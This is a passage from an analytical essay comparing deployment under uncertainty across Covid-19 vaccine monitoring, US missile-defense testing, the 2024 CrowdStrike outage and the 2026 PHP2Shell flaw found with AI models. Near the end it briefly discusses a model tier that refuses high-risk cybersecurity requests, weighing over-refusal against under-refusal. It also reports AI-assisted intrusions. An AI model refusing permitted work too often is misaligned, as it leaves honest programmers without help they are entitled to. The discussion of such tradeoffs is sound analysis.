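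Liability was weaker than in 1976, when people injured by the swine flu vaccine could sue the federal government. In 2020 a federal declaration protected the manufacturers from almost all lawsuits except those over willful misconduct. Injured people had to apply to a government compensation fund, which has paid very few claims.

### Clotting and myocarditis

As with the swine flu vaccine, the trials were too small to measure the rarest side effects. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine caused about four cases per million doses of a syndrome that combines blood clots with a low count of platelets, the blood cells that help form clots. At that rate, the chance of seeing at least one case among the 21,895 people who received the vaccine in the trial was about 8 percent. One case did occur, in the man whose blood clot had led to the trial's pause in October.

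Finding the remaining side effects depended on monitoring after release. American doctors had to report serious illnesses after a Covid-19 vaccination to a national database, and anyone else could report them too. The government also texted volunteers to ask about their symptoms. *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* (Shay, Gee and colleagues, 2021) describes 13,725 reports from the first seven weeks, 97 percent of which were not serious. Reviewers had to find a few clotting cases among them.

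| Problem and vaccine | Decision | Time since first use | Cases known then, per million doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clotting, Johnson & Johnson (US) | National pause, 13 April 2021 | 6 weeks | 0.9 |
| | Official preference for mRNA vaccines, 16 December 2021 | 41 weeks | 3.8 |
| | Strict limits on use, 5 May 2022 | 61 weeks | 3.2 |
| Clotting, AstraZeneca (Britain) | Alternative offered to people under 30, 7 April 2021 | 13 weeks | 4.9 |
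| Myocarditis, mRNA vaccines (US) | Warning, 25 June 2021 | 28 weeks | 41 (second doses, males aged 12–29) |

Healio (2021) reported that the American pause began after six cases of clots with low platelets, one of them fatal, in 6.8 million doses. Coincidence was unlikely because the combination is so unusual and European doctors had already linked it to AstraZeneca's similar vaccine. The pause also let officials warn doctors that heparin, a standard treatment for clots, might make these patients worse.

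By 21 April there were 15 clotting cases, 13 of them in women under 50. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) gives the estimates that the government's advisers used. For every million women over 50 vaccinated, the vaccine would prevent 394 Covid-19 deaths and cause one clotting case. For every million women aged 18 to 49, it would prevent six deaths and cause seven clotting cases, about one of them fatal. The advisers voted 10 to 4 to resume using the vaccine for all adults, and the pause ended on 23 April. The four who voted against wanted a stronger warning for younger women.

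These estimates compared the vaccine with no vaccine. Most Americans could soon choose an mRNA vaccine, which did not cause the syndrome, so the government had good reason to recommend those vaccines long before December. The best argument for keeping Johnson & Johnson's was that it needed only one dose, which suited homeless people and others who might not return for a second. Farizo, Nair and Marks (2022), in *CBER recommendation to revise the Emergency Use Authorization*, eventually counted 60 cases and nine deaths, or about one death for every two million doses. The share of cases that were fatal did not fall after the April warning.

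The pause damaged confidence in the vaccine. In surveys that MacNeil and colleagues cite, the share of Americans willing to take it fell from 49 to 19 percent. Surveys gave conflicting results on whether people also became less willing to take the other vaccines.

In Britain, the estimated risk of blood clots with low platelet counts after AstraZeneca's vaccine kept rising as doctors learned to recognize the syndrome. It was 4.9 cases per million doses on 5 April 2021, according to the Specialist Pharmacy Service's *MHRA provides updated information on cases of blood clots with concurrent thrombocytopenia*, and had more than doubled by the end of the month. The MHRA, Britain's medicines regulator, reported that by 30 June it had reached 14.8 per million after a first dose, but only 1.7 after a second. A program that makes a permanent decision based on its first few weeks of monitoring can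 therefore badly underestimate a rare harm.

Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, took longer to confirm because it also occurs without vaccination and few of the young men most at risk received a vaccine before spring 2021. Israeli officials were investigating cases by late April, and the FDA added its warning two months later. CDC researchers later found about 106 cases per million second doses of Pfizer's vaccine among boys aged 16 and 17. Most patients recovered quickly. In June 2021 the CDC had estimated that a million second doses in males aged 12 to 29 would prevent about 560 hospital stays and six deaths, and cause about 40 cases of myocarditis. Officials could have reduced the risk by spacing the doses further apart, but the CDC did not suggest an eight-week gap for some young males until February 2022.

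### How many lives the vaccines saved

In 2022 a team at Imperial College London estimated that Covid-19 vaccines had prevented 14.4 million deaths worldwide in their first year, or 19.8 million allowing for unrecorded Covid-19 deaths. In 2025 John Ioannidis of Stanford University and colleagues put the total at 2.5 million through October 2024, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 4 million. Much of the difference comes from assumptions about how many people would have caught the virus without vaccines and how many of them would have died. The Imperial estimate also included deaths that vaccines prevented indirectly by slowing the spread.

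Even the lower estimate works out to about 185 lives saved per million doses, compared with about half a death per million from clotting after Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. The benefit varied widely by age. Ioannidis and colleagues estimated that about nine-tenths of the lives saved were those of people over 60. Healthy teenage boys benefited far less and had the highest risk of myocarditis.

American officials became more skeptical of the vaccines in 2025. The FDA said in May that it would want new placebo-controlled trials before approving boosters for healthy people under 65. In June it required labels to give a myocarditis rate of about 27 cases per million doses for males aged 12 to 24, based on the 2023–2024 vaccines. In August the health department began canceling 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. These decisions mostly concern people who already have some immunity,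 so they are weak evidence about whether the 2020 authorizations were right. Britain has examined its own record through a public inquiry. The *UK government response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 4 report* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026) replies to the inquiry's report on vaccines and treatments.

### Whether more haste would have saved more lives

Some scientists and economists argue that regulators were too cautious. In spring 2020 the bioethicist Nir Eyal and the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed human challenge trials, in which researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately expose them to the virus. Suppose 50 people receive a vaccine and 50 a placebo, and exposure infects half of those without protection. If the vaccine is 95 percent effective, about 25 people in the placebo group and one in the vaccine group would be infected. The trial would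 give a clear result within weeks, with a hundred people instead of tens of thousands. Thousands of people volunteered for such trials.

Critics also point to the weeks before Pfizer's vaccine was authorized. Pfizer had planned to analyze its trial results after 32 Covid-19 cases, but dropped that analysis after discussions with the FDA and left samples untested in the meantime. By the time it counted the cases, there were 94. Pfizer announced on 9 November that the vaccine was more than 90 percent effective and applied for authorization on 20 November, once it had the two months of safety data the FDA required. The FDA authorized the vaccine on 11 December. The two-month rule therefore accounted for at most 11 of the 32 days between the announcement and the authorization, and the FDA's review took the other 21.

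Starting vaccination those 32 days earlier might have saved roughly 3,600 lives. Pfizer had about six million doses ready for the United States in mid-December, enough for three million people. The estimate assumes that three million Americans over 65 gained four weeks of protection from a vaccine 90 percent effective against death, at the winter peak, when Covid-19 was killing about one in 3,000 people in that age group each week (3,000,000 × 4 ÷ 3,000 × 0.9). Giving the doses to nursing homes would have saved more lives, because residents were dying at a much higher rate. But Pfizer had fewer doses ready in November, and protection took a week or two to develop.

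Later decisions about scarce doses probably mattered more. At the end of December 2020, Britain chose to give second doses up to 12 weeks after the first so that more people could get a first dose sooner. The FDA kept the three- or four-week gaps used in the trials because, according to GAO, it lacked enough data on how well a single dose protected people. In later studies, a longer gap often produced a stronger immune response, so Britain's choice seems to have been better, though officials made it on incomplete evidence.

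The case for waiting depends largely on trust. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who said they would get a Covid-19 vaccine fell from 72 percent in May 2020 to 51 percent in September, while the White House was pressing for speed. It recovered to 60 percent in November. The rule may have helped, but so did good trial results. Losing trust could have done as much harm as delay. If an authorization that looked political had kept another 5 percent of older Americans unvaccinated during four weeks like those of the winter peak, roughly 3,300 more people would have died.

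Challenge trials faced practical obstacles too. Britain announced a program in October 2020 but did not infect its first volunteers until March 2021, partly because researchers had to manufacture a suitable virus and find a safe dose. The 36 volunteers were all aged 18 to 30, and none became seriously ill. A trial in this group could not have shown how well a vaccine protected people in their eighties, and researchers would still have had to give the vaccine to thousands of other people to test its safety. Starting earlier might have made challenge trials useful for choosing among vaccine candidates, but factories could not have supplied many more doses in the autumn of 2020.

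The government's review was the easiest place to save time, because it could have been faster with the same evidence. Britain's regulator examined Pfizer's results as they arrived and authorized the vaccine on 2 December, nine days before the FDA. The FDA reanalyzed the raw data and held a public meeting of its advisers on 10 December, which may have helped people trust the decision. Both regulators relied on the same main trial and reached the same conclusion.

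## American missile defense since 2002

The US military has never used the interceptors that guard the country against long-range missiles in a real attack, so everything it knows about them comes from tests. President George W. Bush ordered them into service before most of those tests had taken place. With Covid-19 vaccines, doctors soon learned how well they worked because vaccinated people were exposed to the virus right away.

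The system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), has 44 interceptors in silos, 40 in Alaska and four in California. Its purpose is to stop a small attack by a country such as North Korea. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2012) describes the steps:

1. Satellites detect the heat of a launch and alert commanders.
2. Radars on land and at sea track everything the missile releases and try to pick out the warhead from spent motors, debris and decoys.
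3. Once the warhead's path is clear enough, a crew launches an interceptor, a rocket that carries a "kill vehicle" toward the point where the two should meet.
4. The kill vehicle separates, finds the warhead with its own sensors and steers into it with small thrusters, above the atmosphere.

The kill vehicle needs no explosive because it and the warhead can approach each other at 10 kilometers per second. At that speed, each kilogram hits with about 12 times the energy of a kilogram of TNT. But the kill vehicle has to hit the warhead rather than a decoy, and with no air to slow it down, a light balloon decoy travels as fast as a heavy warhead.

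### The order to deploy by 2004

In 1998 a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld reported that the United States had underestimated the missile threat. In January 2002 Rumsfeld, by then defense secretary, created the Missile Defense Agency and exempted it from much of the Pentagon's normal procedure. According to Government Executive's *Oversight of missile defense agency reduced* (2002), the agency no longer had to set detailed requirements for new weapons or report on schedules and costs. The Pentagon's independent test office would not oversee many of the agency's tests. Pete Aldridge, the Pentagon's head of purchasing, said the aim was to remove intrusive paperwork and overlapping requests for information.

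Some of the paperwork was probably needless, but the requirements documents mattered for safety. They state what a weapon must be able to do before the Pentagon buys it. Without such a document, no test result could show that the interceptor had fallen short. *Big Dreams Still Need Oversight*, a critique by the watchdog group POGO, adds that the test office did not have full access to the agency's test documents.

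On 17 December 2002, Bush announced that the United States would begin fielding the system in 2004. In a test six days earlier, the kill vehicle had failed to separate from its rocket. The official text, which SpaceNews reproduced, called for up to 20 ground-based interceptors. Prototypes and test equipment were to provide an early capability, which the agency would improve later.

The argument for this was that some defense is better than none. If North Korea built a missile that could reach American cities, even an unreliable interceptor might stop it. The agency needed silos and interceptors for testing anyway. This is a reasonable case for concurrency, which the Air Force had used for its first long-range missiles, but it depends on finding the faults quickly and on leaders knowing how weak the early defense is.

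### Interceptors before intercepts

The Missile Defense Agency put its first interceptor in a silo in 2004, on schedule. That type of interceptor first hit a target in September 2006. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions*, a 2006 review, found that the agency had fielded its first set of missile defenses faster than planned, but with fewer weapons and at a cost about $1 billion above its $6.7 billion goal.

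| Period | Attempts to hit a target | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| October 1999 – December 2002 | 8 | 5 |
| December 2004 – December 2008 | 6 | 3 |
| January 2010 – July 2013 | 3 | 0 |
| June 2014 – December 2023 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 21 | 12 |

The total mixes very different tests. In several early ones, the target broadcast its own position. In the first hit, in 1999, data from the test range guided the interceptor close to the target, according to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*. Some of the misses also reveal little about the kill vehicle, because two interceptors never left the ground and in 2007 a target flew off course.

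In 2004, two years before the first version hit a target, the agency approved production of a second version. It had delivered 12 when it halted deliveries in 2011, after the second version had failed both of its tests. The first failure, in January 2010, happened because a worker had left out a lockwire, a small part that holds a fastener in place. The Arms Control Association's *Advice From a Missile Defense Sleuth*, by a former GAO investigator, reports that officials told GAO they had become inattentive to weaknesses in quality control while speeding up the program.

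The second failure, that December, was more troubling. The kill vehicle reached the target area and identified the right object but missed it. Investigators traced the fault to the unit that measures the vehicle's motion, and concluded that the unit needed a redesign. They also concluded that no ground test could reproduce the conditions that caused the failure.

The agency had used two of the 12 interceptors in the failed tests. Its officials expected to spend about $180 million on the other ten, or $18 million each. Refitting the first version cost another $14 million to $24 million per interceptor. The cost of flight tests to prove that the second version worked rose from $236 million to about $1 billion, and that version did not hit a target until June 2014. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes GAO's later conclusion that producing interceptors before testing them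 had contributed to a delay of six and a half years and about $1.75 billion in extra costs.

In 2013 the defense secretary ordered 14 more interceptors by the end of 2017. GAO advised the Pentagon not to produce a further upgrade until the upgrade had hit a target. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *More Problems with U.S. Missile Defense Interceptors*, the Pentagon agreed to delay putting the upgraded interceptors into silos but refused to delay making them, citing the deadline. This was much closer to spending at risk than the 2004 approach was. The upgrade hit its target in May 2017, and the Missile Defense Agency met the deadline.

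### The cancelled kill vehicle

In 2015 the agency also began work on a more reliable replacement, the Redesigned Kill Vehicle. A Pentagon office that analyzes programs recommended developing several designs for its components until the main one was shown to work. The agency declined because this would probably have delayed the first deliveries, according to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2020). It therefore went without the kind of backup that OSRD had during the Second World War, when it funded two ways of making penicillin.

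The design relied on commercial parts and on components from a naval interceptor. Defense Daily reports that GAO considered this reliance the most significant issue in the program's failure. The expected cost more than tripled. The Pentagon stopped work in May 2019 and cancelled the project that August, after spending $1.21 billion, according to Defense News' *Cost tripled for missile defense warhead, despite prior warnings, GAO finds* (2020). The agency told GAO that it had actively managed the technical risks until it was clear the contractor could not overcome them. GAO replied that the agency itself had chosen components with known performance risks.

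The cancellation wasted money, but it came before any of the new kill vehicles reached a silo. The next attempt, the Next Generation Interceptor, had a target date of 2028. Defense News (2024) reports that the program's managers again planned to overlap design and production so that flight tests could start sooner.

### A defense that nobody uses

An interceptor that has stopped working in its silo injures nobody, so accident counts don't include it. Monitoring after release detected rare vaccine side effects among thousands of reports, but it provides almost no data on interceptors. The Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) system made 13 attempts to hit a target in the 19 years after its first interceptor went on duty. Each attempt uses up an interceptor and can cost more than $200 million.

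Shorter-range American defenses have benefited from regular use. American crews have fired at Iranian missiles from destroyers and from the Army's THAAD batteries. *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, the fiscal year 2025 assessment by the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), describes the Missile Defense Agency's analysis of real attacks as highly valuable for improving software and identifying what to test next. But combat helps only if someone collects the evidence, and the test office has no access to the Army's data on Patriot's performance in Ukraine.

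Computer simulation has to fill most of the gap for GMD. But the test office warns that nobody can fully assess the effectiveness of the whole missile defense system without a detailed digital model of it, and the agency stopped funding that model in fiscal year 2024.

Firing several interceptors at each warhead helps less if they can all fail for the same reason. At the rate in the test record, 12 hits in 21 attempts, the chance that four interceptors all miss is (9/21)⁴, or about 3 percent, if the misses are independent. The defense would then work about 97 percent of the time. But if there is a one-in-five chance that every interceptor has the same hidden fault that makes it miss, the defense can't work more than 80 percent of the time, however many interceptors the crew fires. The faulty motion sensor was such a fault, because it was part of the second version's design.

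### What a president might believe

In October 2017, President Trump said in a television interview that American missiles could knock out an incoming missile "97 percent of the time". He applied the figure to a single interceptor, but no test record supported that rate.

Suppose a president is considering a strike on an enemy's missile sites and expects one missile to survive and be launched at an American city. If the president believes the defense works 97 percent of the time, the risk of losing the city appears to be 3 percent. If it really works half the time, the risk is 50 percent, and a president who knew that might choose to negotiate instead.

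From the start, officials could easily have been overconfident in the system. GAO warned in 2004 that officials and Congress did not fully understand what it would be able to do. In July 2006 North Korea launched a long-range missile, which failed within a minute. President Bush said afterward that his commanders had given the defense "a reasonable chance" of shooting it down. By then, the type of interceptor in the silos had never hit a target, and it had failed to launch in the two most recent attempts.

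But confidence in a defense can also give a leader less reason to strike first, since interceptors might stop the missile in flight. Before that launch, two former Pentagon officials, William Perry and Ashton Carter, had publicly urged Bush to destroy the missile on its pad. Bush decided to wait, though nobody outside the White House can say how much the interceptors influenced him.

### The case for the interceptors

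Defenders of GMD argue that it does not have to be reliable to deter an attack. An enemy with only a few missiles can't be sure that any of them would get through, and would face American retaliation either way. The 2017 test was the first against a target in the class of an intercontinental missile. Afterward, the agency's director, Vice Admiral Jim Syring, called the system a "capable, credible deterrent", The Washington Times reported. He also said the test had replicated a threat the agency was worried about.

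In March 2019 the agency fired two interceptors at one target, a test it had once planned for 2011. According to The National Interest's *Missile Defense in Trouble?*, the first destroyed the mock warhead and the second hit another object among the debris. At a U.S. House hearing, a member said GAO's witness had acknowledged that the test might be the hardest in the program's history.

The four hits since 2014 are good evidence of improvement. A system with a 50 percent hit rate would hit four times in a row only about 6 percent of the time. But one with a 70 percent hit rate would do so about a quarter of the time, so four hits are too few to distinguish a fairly good interceptor from an excellent one.

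Official judgments have differed on how much the tests prove. In early 2016 the test office concluded that GMD could defend the country against a limited attack from North Korea or Iran, while GAO found the flight tests insufficient to demonstrate a useful defense, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The test office most recently assessed that GMD can stop a small number of missiles that use simple countermeasures. That capability is worth having against North Korea. It came after the Pentagon had spent about $53 billion over 25 years, and the agency could have achieved it without producing a second version before the first had worked.

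### Golden Dome

In January 2025 Trump ordered a far larger defense, now called Golden Dome, against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles and other airborne weapons. General Michael Guetlein, who heads the program, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2026 that he aimed to have an operational capability by the summer of 2028, with the full design following in the 2030s (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities*, 2026).

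At the same hearing, Marc Berkowitz, an assistant defense secretary, testified that the country had no defense against hypersonic or advanced cruise missiles and very little against a ballistic missile attack larger than North Korea could launch. Senator Angus King asked why the threat of retaliation, which had worked against the Soviet Union, would not work against China. Berkowitz answered that the United States now faced several nuclear-armed rivals and that a shield would strengthen deterrence. In this answer he gave a reason to build more defenses but did not explain why the first ones must be ready by 2028.

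The cost is also in dispute. Guetlein's budget is $185 billion, but the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that the shield could cost up to $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The two figures may describe different systems. *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) reports that a CBO official told senators the program had first briefed his office five days before a hearing on 29 September.

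Guetlein has what he calls "unprecedented authorities", including operational control of the Missile Defense Agency, which still has its special powers from 2002. Almost all of the program's money has come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the majority party in Congress pass spending without the other party's votes. Berkowitz defended this as faster and more flexible, but King objected that it avoided the usual scrutiny. House and Senate negotiators complained that the administration had not supplied budget data Congress had required, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome Budget Data Still Lacking, Impeding Oversight, Appropriators Say*.

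Avoiding scrutiny has made Golden Dome easier to cut. In 2025 the Pentagon forbade officials to discuss the program. By August 2026 General Guetlein was warning that "there is no Golden Dome" unless Congress made funding it a priority (Novelly, 2026, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*). In November a Republican-led committee sharply cut the program's $17 billion request in a draft bill and warned that relying on reconciliation "threatens" the program's success (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*).

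Independent testing has also weakened. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that the Pentagon cut its test office's staff in 2025 and that GAO concluded this made weapons more likely to reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", though GAO identified no case of this. The office had been useful as recently as December 2024, when it rejected the Missile Defense Agency's test plan because the plan lacked resources. The agency then received money to replace one aging test ship and part of the money for a second.

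Guetlein told the senators that he had a testing strategy and could switch to other technologies if a component was not ready in time. At GMD's past rate of testing, the program would attempt only one or two intercepts between that hearing and the summer of 2028. In 2025 the agency began planning much more frequent tests, and Golden Dome will need them to reveal its faults before it becomes operational.

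## Repairing software and encryption before AI-equipped attackers strike, 2024–2026

A fault in security software can crash millions of computers within minutes, whereas one in a missile interceptor can stay hidden for years. Security companies update their products constantly because attackers keep changing their methods. This work has become more urgent since 2024, as AI models have become very good at finding software flaws. Defenders want to repair as many of these flaws as they can before attackers have equally good models.

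### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike, a company that protects others against hackers, caused one of the largest computer failures on record. Its Falcon program watches for signs of an attack from deep inside Windows, where a single error can crash the whole computer. The company had some 29,000 customers, according to Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Blames Crash on Buggy Security Content Update*.

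CrowdStrike tested new versions of its software, tried them on its own computers and gave them to early adopters before offering them to everyone. Its urgent threat updates, small files that described attackers' latest methods, skipped these stages, as The Stack explains, because the company wanted to respond to new threats "at operational speed". An attacker can use a new technique on many networks in a day, so a description that arrives a week later may protect hardly anyone.

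On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released an update for its Falcon security software, meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques (CrowdStrike, 2024). The main safeguard left was an automatic checker, but it had a bug and let a faulty file through. The file required Falcon to examine 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing one, it read memory it should not have touched, and Windows crashed. Earlier files of the same type had caused no trouble since the spring, but none had used the 21st item, so their record did not show that this file was safe.

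CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed. That was less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, though the share of Falcon's users would be more informative. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. Many computers crashed every time they restarted, so technicians had to delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99 percent of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July.

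Staged release would have prevented most of this. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1 percent of its users and waited an hour, roughly 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The other users would have received the file an hour later, which seems a minor delay for a file meant to collect data. CrowdStrike skipped the stages because the file belonged to a category of urgent updates, whether or not this one was urgent. NASA made a similar mistake in 1967, when it left its safety office out of the Apollo pad test because the test was not listed as hazardous.

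Afterward, CrowdStrike promised to send urgent updates to a small group first, then release them more widely in stages while watching for crashes. It also planned to test the program with deliberately faulty data. By 6 August it had upgraded its tests and added deployment stages, according to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024).

### Why AI turned repair into a race

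Every large program contains errors, and some of them let an outsider take control of the computer. Security researchers call such an error a vulnerability, a method of using it an exploit, and a repair a patch. Until recently, finding a serious vulnerability in well-tested software took a skilled person weeks or months. Many copies of an AI model can search the same code at once, for an attacker as easily as for a defender.

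Defenders have to repair every flaw because an attacker needs only one to get in. But a patch protects everyone who installs it, even if attackers already know about the flaw. If defenders get a good model first, they can in principle fix most of the old flaws before attackers get a similar model.

The size of that advantage depends on how fast people make repairs. Suppose a model finds 1,000 serious flaws, the software's maintainers repair 200 a month, and attackers get a similar model after five months. The maintainers finish just in time. If the model instead finds 1,000 flaws every month, 4,000 are still open when the attackers get theirs, and intruders have a strong reason to steal the defenders' list of them.

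Google was among the first to try this. In November 2024 it announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found an exploitable flaw in the database program SQLite, which the developers fixed before it reached an official release. A later agent, CodeMender, also writes the repairs. In October 2025 Google reported that CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, after human researchers reviewed them. Much of the internet runs on open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse.

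### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, but gave it only to selected partners for defensive work, an arrangement it called Project Glasswing. The company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare, according to *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026).

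The launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation, the bank JPMorganChase and CrowdStrike, according to WaveSpeed. Willison notes that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws by the time of the announcement, including some in every major operating system and browser. One flaw in the operating system OpenBSD was 27 years old, and one in the video software FFmpeg was 16, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Mythos Preview With Partner-Only Access Under Project Glasswing*. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to use the model and $4 million for open-source security groups.

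Those sums do more to help find flaws than to help repair them. The credits can pay for a model to draft patches, but someone who knows the program still has to decide whether a patch is safe, and in open-source projects that person is often a volunteer.

The flaws Mythos found were real, but some people suspected a sales trick. InfoQ (2026) describes a Reddit discussion in which users compared Mythos to GPT-2, which OpenAI at first withheld as too dangerous in 2019 and which turned out to be fairly harmless. The suspicion was reasonable, since a company gains publicity by calling its product too powerful to sell, but later events in 2026 make the comparison look wrong. The count of thousands covers flaws the model had found, and to judge how much safer anyone is, we would need to know how many people have since repaired and how many of those repairs have been installed.

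Unlike the small group in a vaccine trial, which bears the risk, the small group given access to the model under Glasswing got the protection. Everyone else depended on these partners to repair shared software and keep the model from leaking. Anthropic chose the partners itself. It published a 244-page model card on the model's abilities, its first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The card gave outsiders a good deal to criticize, but they had no power to delay the project or widen access.

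### From a withheld model to withheld abilities

Anthropic later released one such model under two names so that it could sell the model while restricting its most dangerous uses. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* describes the arrangement for version 5.1, which became generally available on 1 September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 refused high-risk requests in cybersecurity and the life sciences or passed them to Anthropic's Opus models. Claude Mythos 5.1 had looser safeguards and was available only to organizations Anthropic had vetted.

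Anthropic kept this division when it introduced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Anyone can use Fable, and organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Splitting the model spread its benefits far beyond the Glasswing partners, but it also replaced a simple barrier with a more complicated one, because Fable has to recognize dangerous requests. That is difficult in cybersecurity because a programmer repairing a flaw and a thief planning to exploit it may start by asking the same question. If Fable refuses too often, honest programmers go without help, and if it refuses too rarely, the restriction on Mythos achieves little.

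In OpenAI's Patch the Planet program, security firms and OpenAI's models examine open-source projects. The projects that have joined include PHP, a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites.

### The PHP flaw that waited two years

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes how developers saw the first signs of PHP's most serious flaw in 2024, without AI. That year the French firm Quarkslab carried out PHP's first outside security audit in years. While fixing one of the problems it reported, a developer noticed another in the way PHP handles memory.

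PHP limits how much memory each request to a website may use. If a request hit the limit at exactly the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. In theory, an attacker could use this to run commands on the server without a password, but nobody had found a way to do it.

The security team worked out several repairs, but each had a drawback. One might break older websites, another might make servers easier to knock offline, and another required changes to many of other people's add-ons. The team needed consensus to decide, but its members could not agree and feared the consequences of choosing badly. Work stopped and restarted over months. The Foundation calls the delay a "structural failure" and also blames a shortage of people. The team has since begun to allow majority decisions.

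The Foundation's staff scanned PHP with Claude Mythos earlier in 2026, but an exploitable flaw apparently remained. On 30 July the security firm Calif began an audit under Patch the Planet. On 11 August one of its researchers reported a working exploit, and OpenAI independently reported its root cause the same day. Later that month Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reported another way to exploit the flaw. The researchers also found a second, related flaw, and the pair became known as PHP2Shell.

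These reports ended the argument over whether the flaw mattered, and the Foundation made repairing it its first priority. They also meant that the flaw would not stay secret, because if two teams could find it by the same day, others could too. However, these two teams were working in the same program and may have looked in similar places.

### Seventy-one days of secrecy

Attackers can find a flaw by comparing a patched program with the old version, so publishing a patch also reveals the flaw. PHP's developers therefore first shared the patch privately with the largest web hosting companies, which could protect many sites at once, and planned a public release for October. This practice is called coordinated disclosure.

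Waiting becomes riskier as more people search for flaws. If an attacker has a 10 percent chance each month of finding the flaw independently, the chance over the 71 days between the August reports and the October release is about 22 percent. If better models raise the monthly chance to 30 percent, it becomes 57 percent. A period of secrecy that made sense in 2020 may therefore be too long now, even though maintainers need as much time as before to write a good patch.

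They may need more, because AI has also left them with many more reports to handle. In the three and a half months after 1 July, the PHP security team published 15 vulnerabilities and dealt with more than 100 reports that were mistaken, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the team as a small group of volunteers and contractors, one of whom reads each report and tries to reproduce the problem before anyone rules on it. AI helps them sort the reports, but the Foundation still has a person decide every case and work on every patch. This slows the team down but keeps a safeguard that CrowdStrike's urgent updates lacked.

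### The leak and the day offline

The identification numbers of the two flaws began to circulate online on the afternoon of 20 October, which the Foundation says was two days before the planned release. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a user of a programmers' forum had leaked some information about the flaws. The developers moved the release forward to 21 October, according to *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (EconoTimes, 2026).

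Many operators shut their sites before the patch arrived. Yaktu's *Deux failles de PHP entraînent la mise hors ligne de nombreux sites* (2026) reports that in France, several ministries, the tax portal and the weather service put up maintenance pages at the request of the national cybersecurity agency. The Wikimedia Foundation took some systems offline, and some readers temporarily could not open parts of Wikipedia. Alion's *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊 維基媒體預防性下線部分系統、Wikipedia一度無法存取* (2026) reports that agencies in Britain, the European Union and the United States advised anyone who could not patch at once to consider going offline too.

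Stop authority worked as it should here. Each operator could take its own site offline without anyone's permission, and the stop lasted hours rather than months. Knowing when to restart was harder. Operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the patch and how to check that it was installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

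Some site owners could not patch because the developers repaired only version 8.2 and later, though the flaws affected versions going back more than a decade. They had to move to a newer version, which can mean rewriting parts of a site.

### The attacks that followed

Somebody knew about the flaws before the leak. Amazon runs decoy servers that record what intruders do, and on 17 October one recorded an attempt to exploit PHP2Shell. Amazon could not tell whether the attacker had discovered the flaws or learned of them from someone who was supposed to keep them secret.

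Poireault gives Cloudflare's figures for attempts after that. Greig (2026) reports the successes in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, citing the security firms GreyNoise and Dream.

| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Attempts Cloudflare saw in the 10 hours before the patch | Thousands |
| In the first 45 minutes after it | Tens of thousands |
| Within two hours | Hundreds of thousands |
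| By the next day | Millions |
| Successes GreyNoise saw by 29 October | At least 6 |
| Firewalls Dream found under an intruder's control | 24 |

Most of the attempts were probably automated and had little chance of success. PHP2Shell was hard to exploit, and an attacker generally had to adapt the method to each kind of system.

The intruder that Dream tracked started with about 19,000 firewalls exposed to the internet, narrowed the list to 240 in four countries, and broke into 24 of them, mostly on 23 and 24 October. On 22 of the firewalls, the intruder only left a hidden way back in. The other two belonged to a network affiliated with the US government, and there the intruder also took passwords and private keys. Dream suspected a Chinese group. It found traces of the Chinese AI models DeepSeek and Kimi, and of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots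 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes the attack as AI-assisted and counts 25 machines instead of 24.

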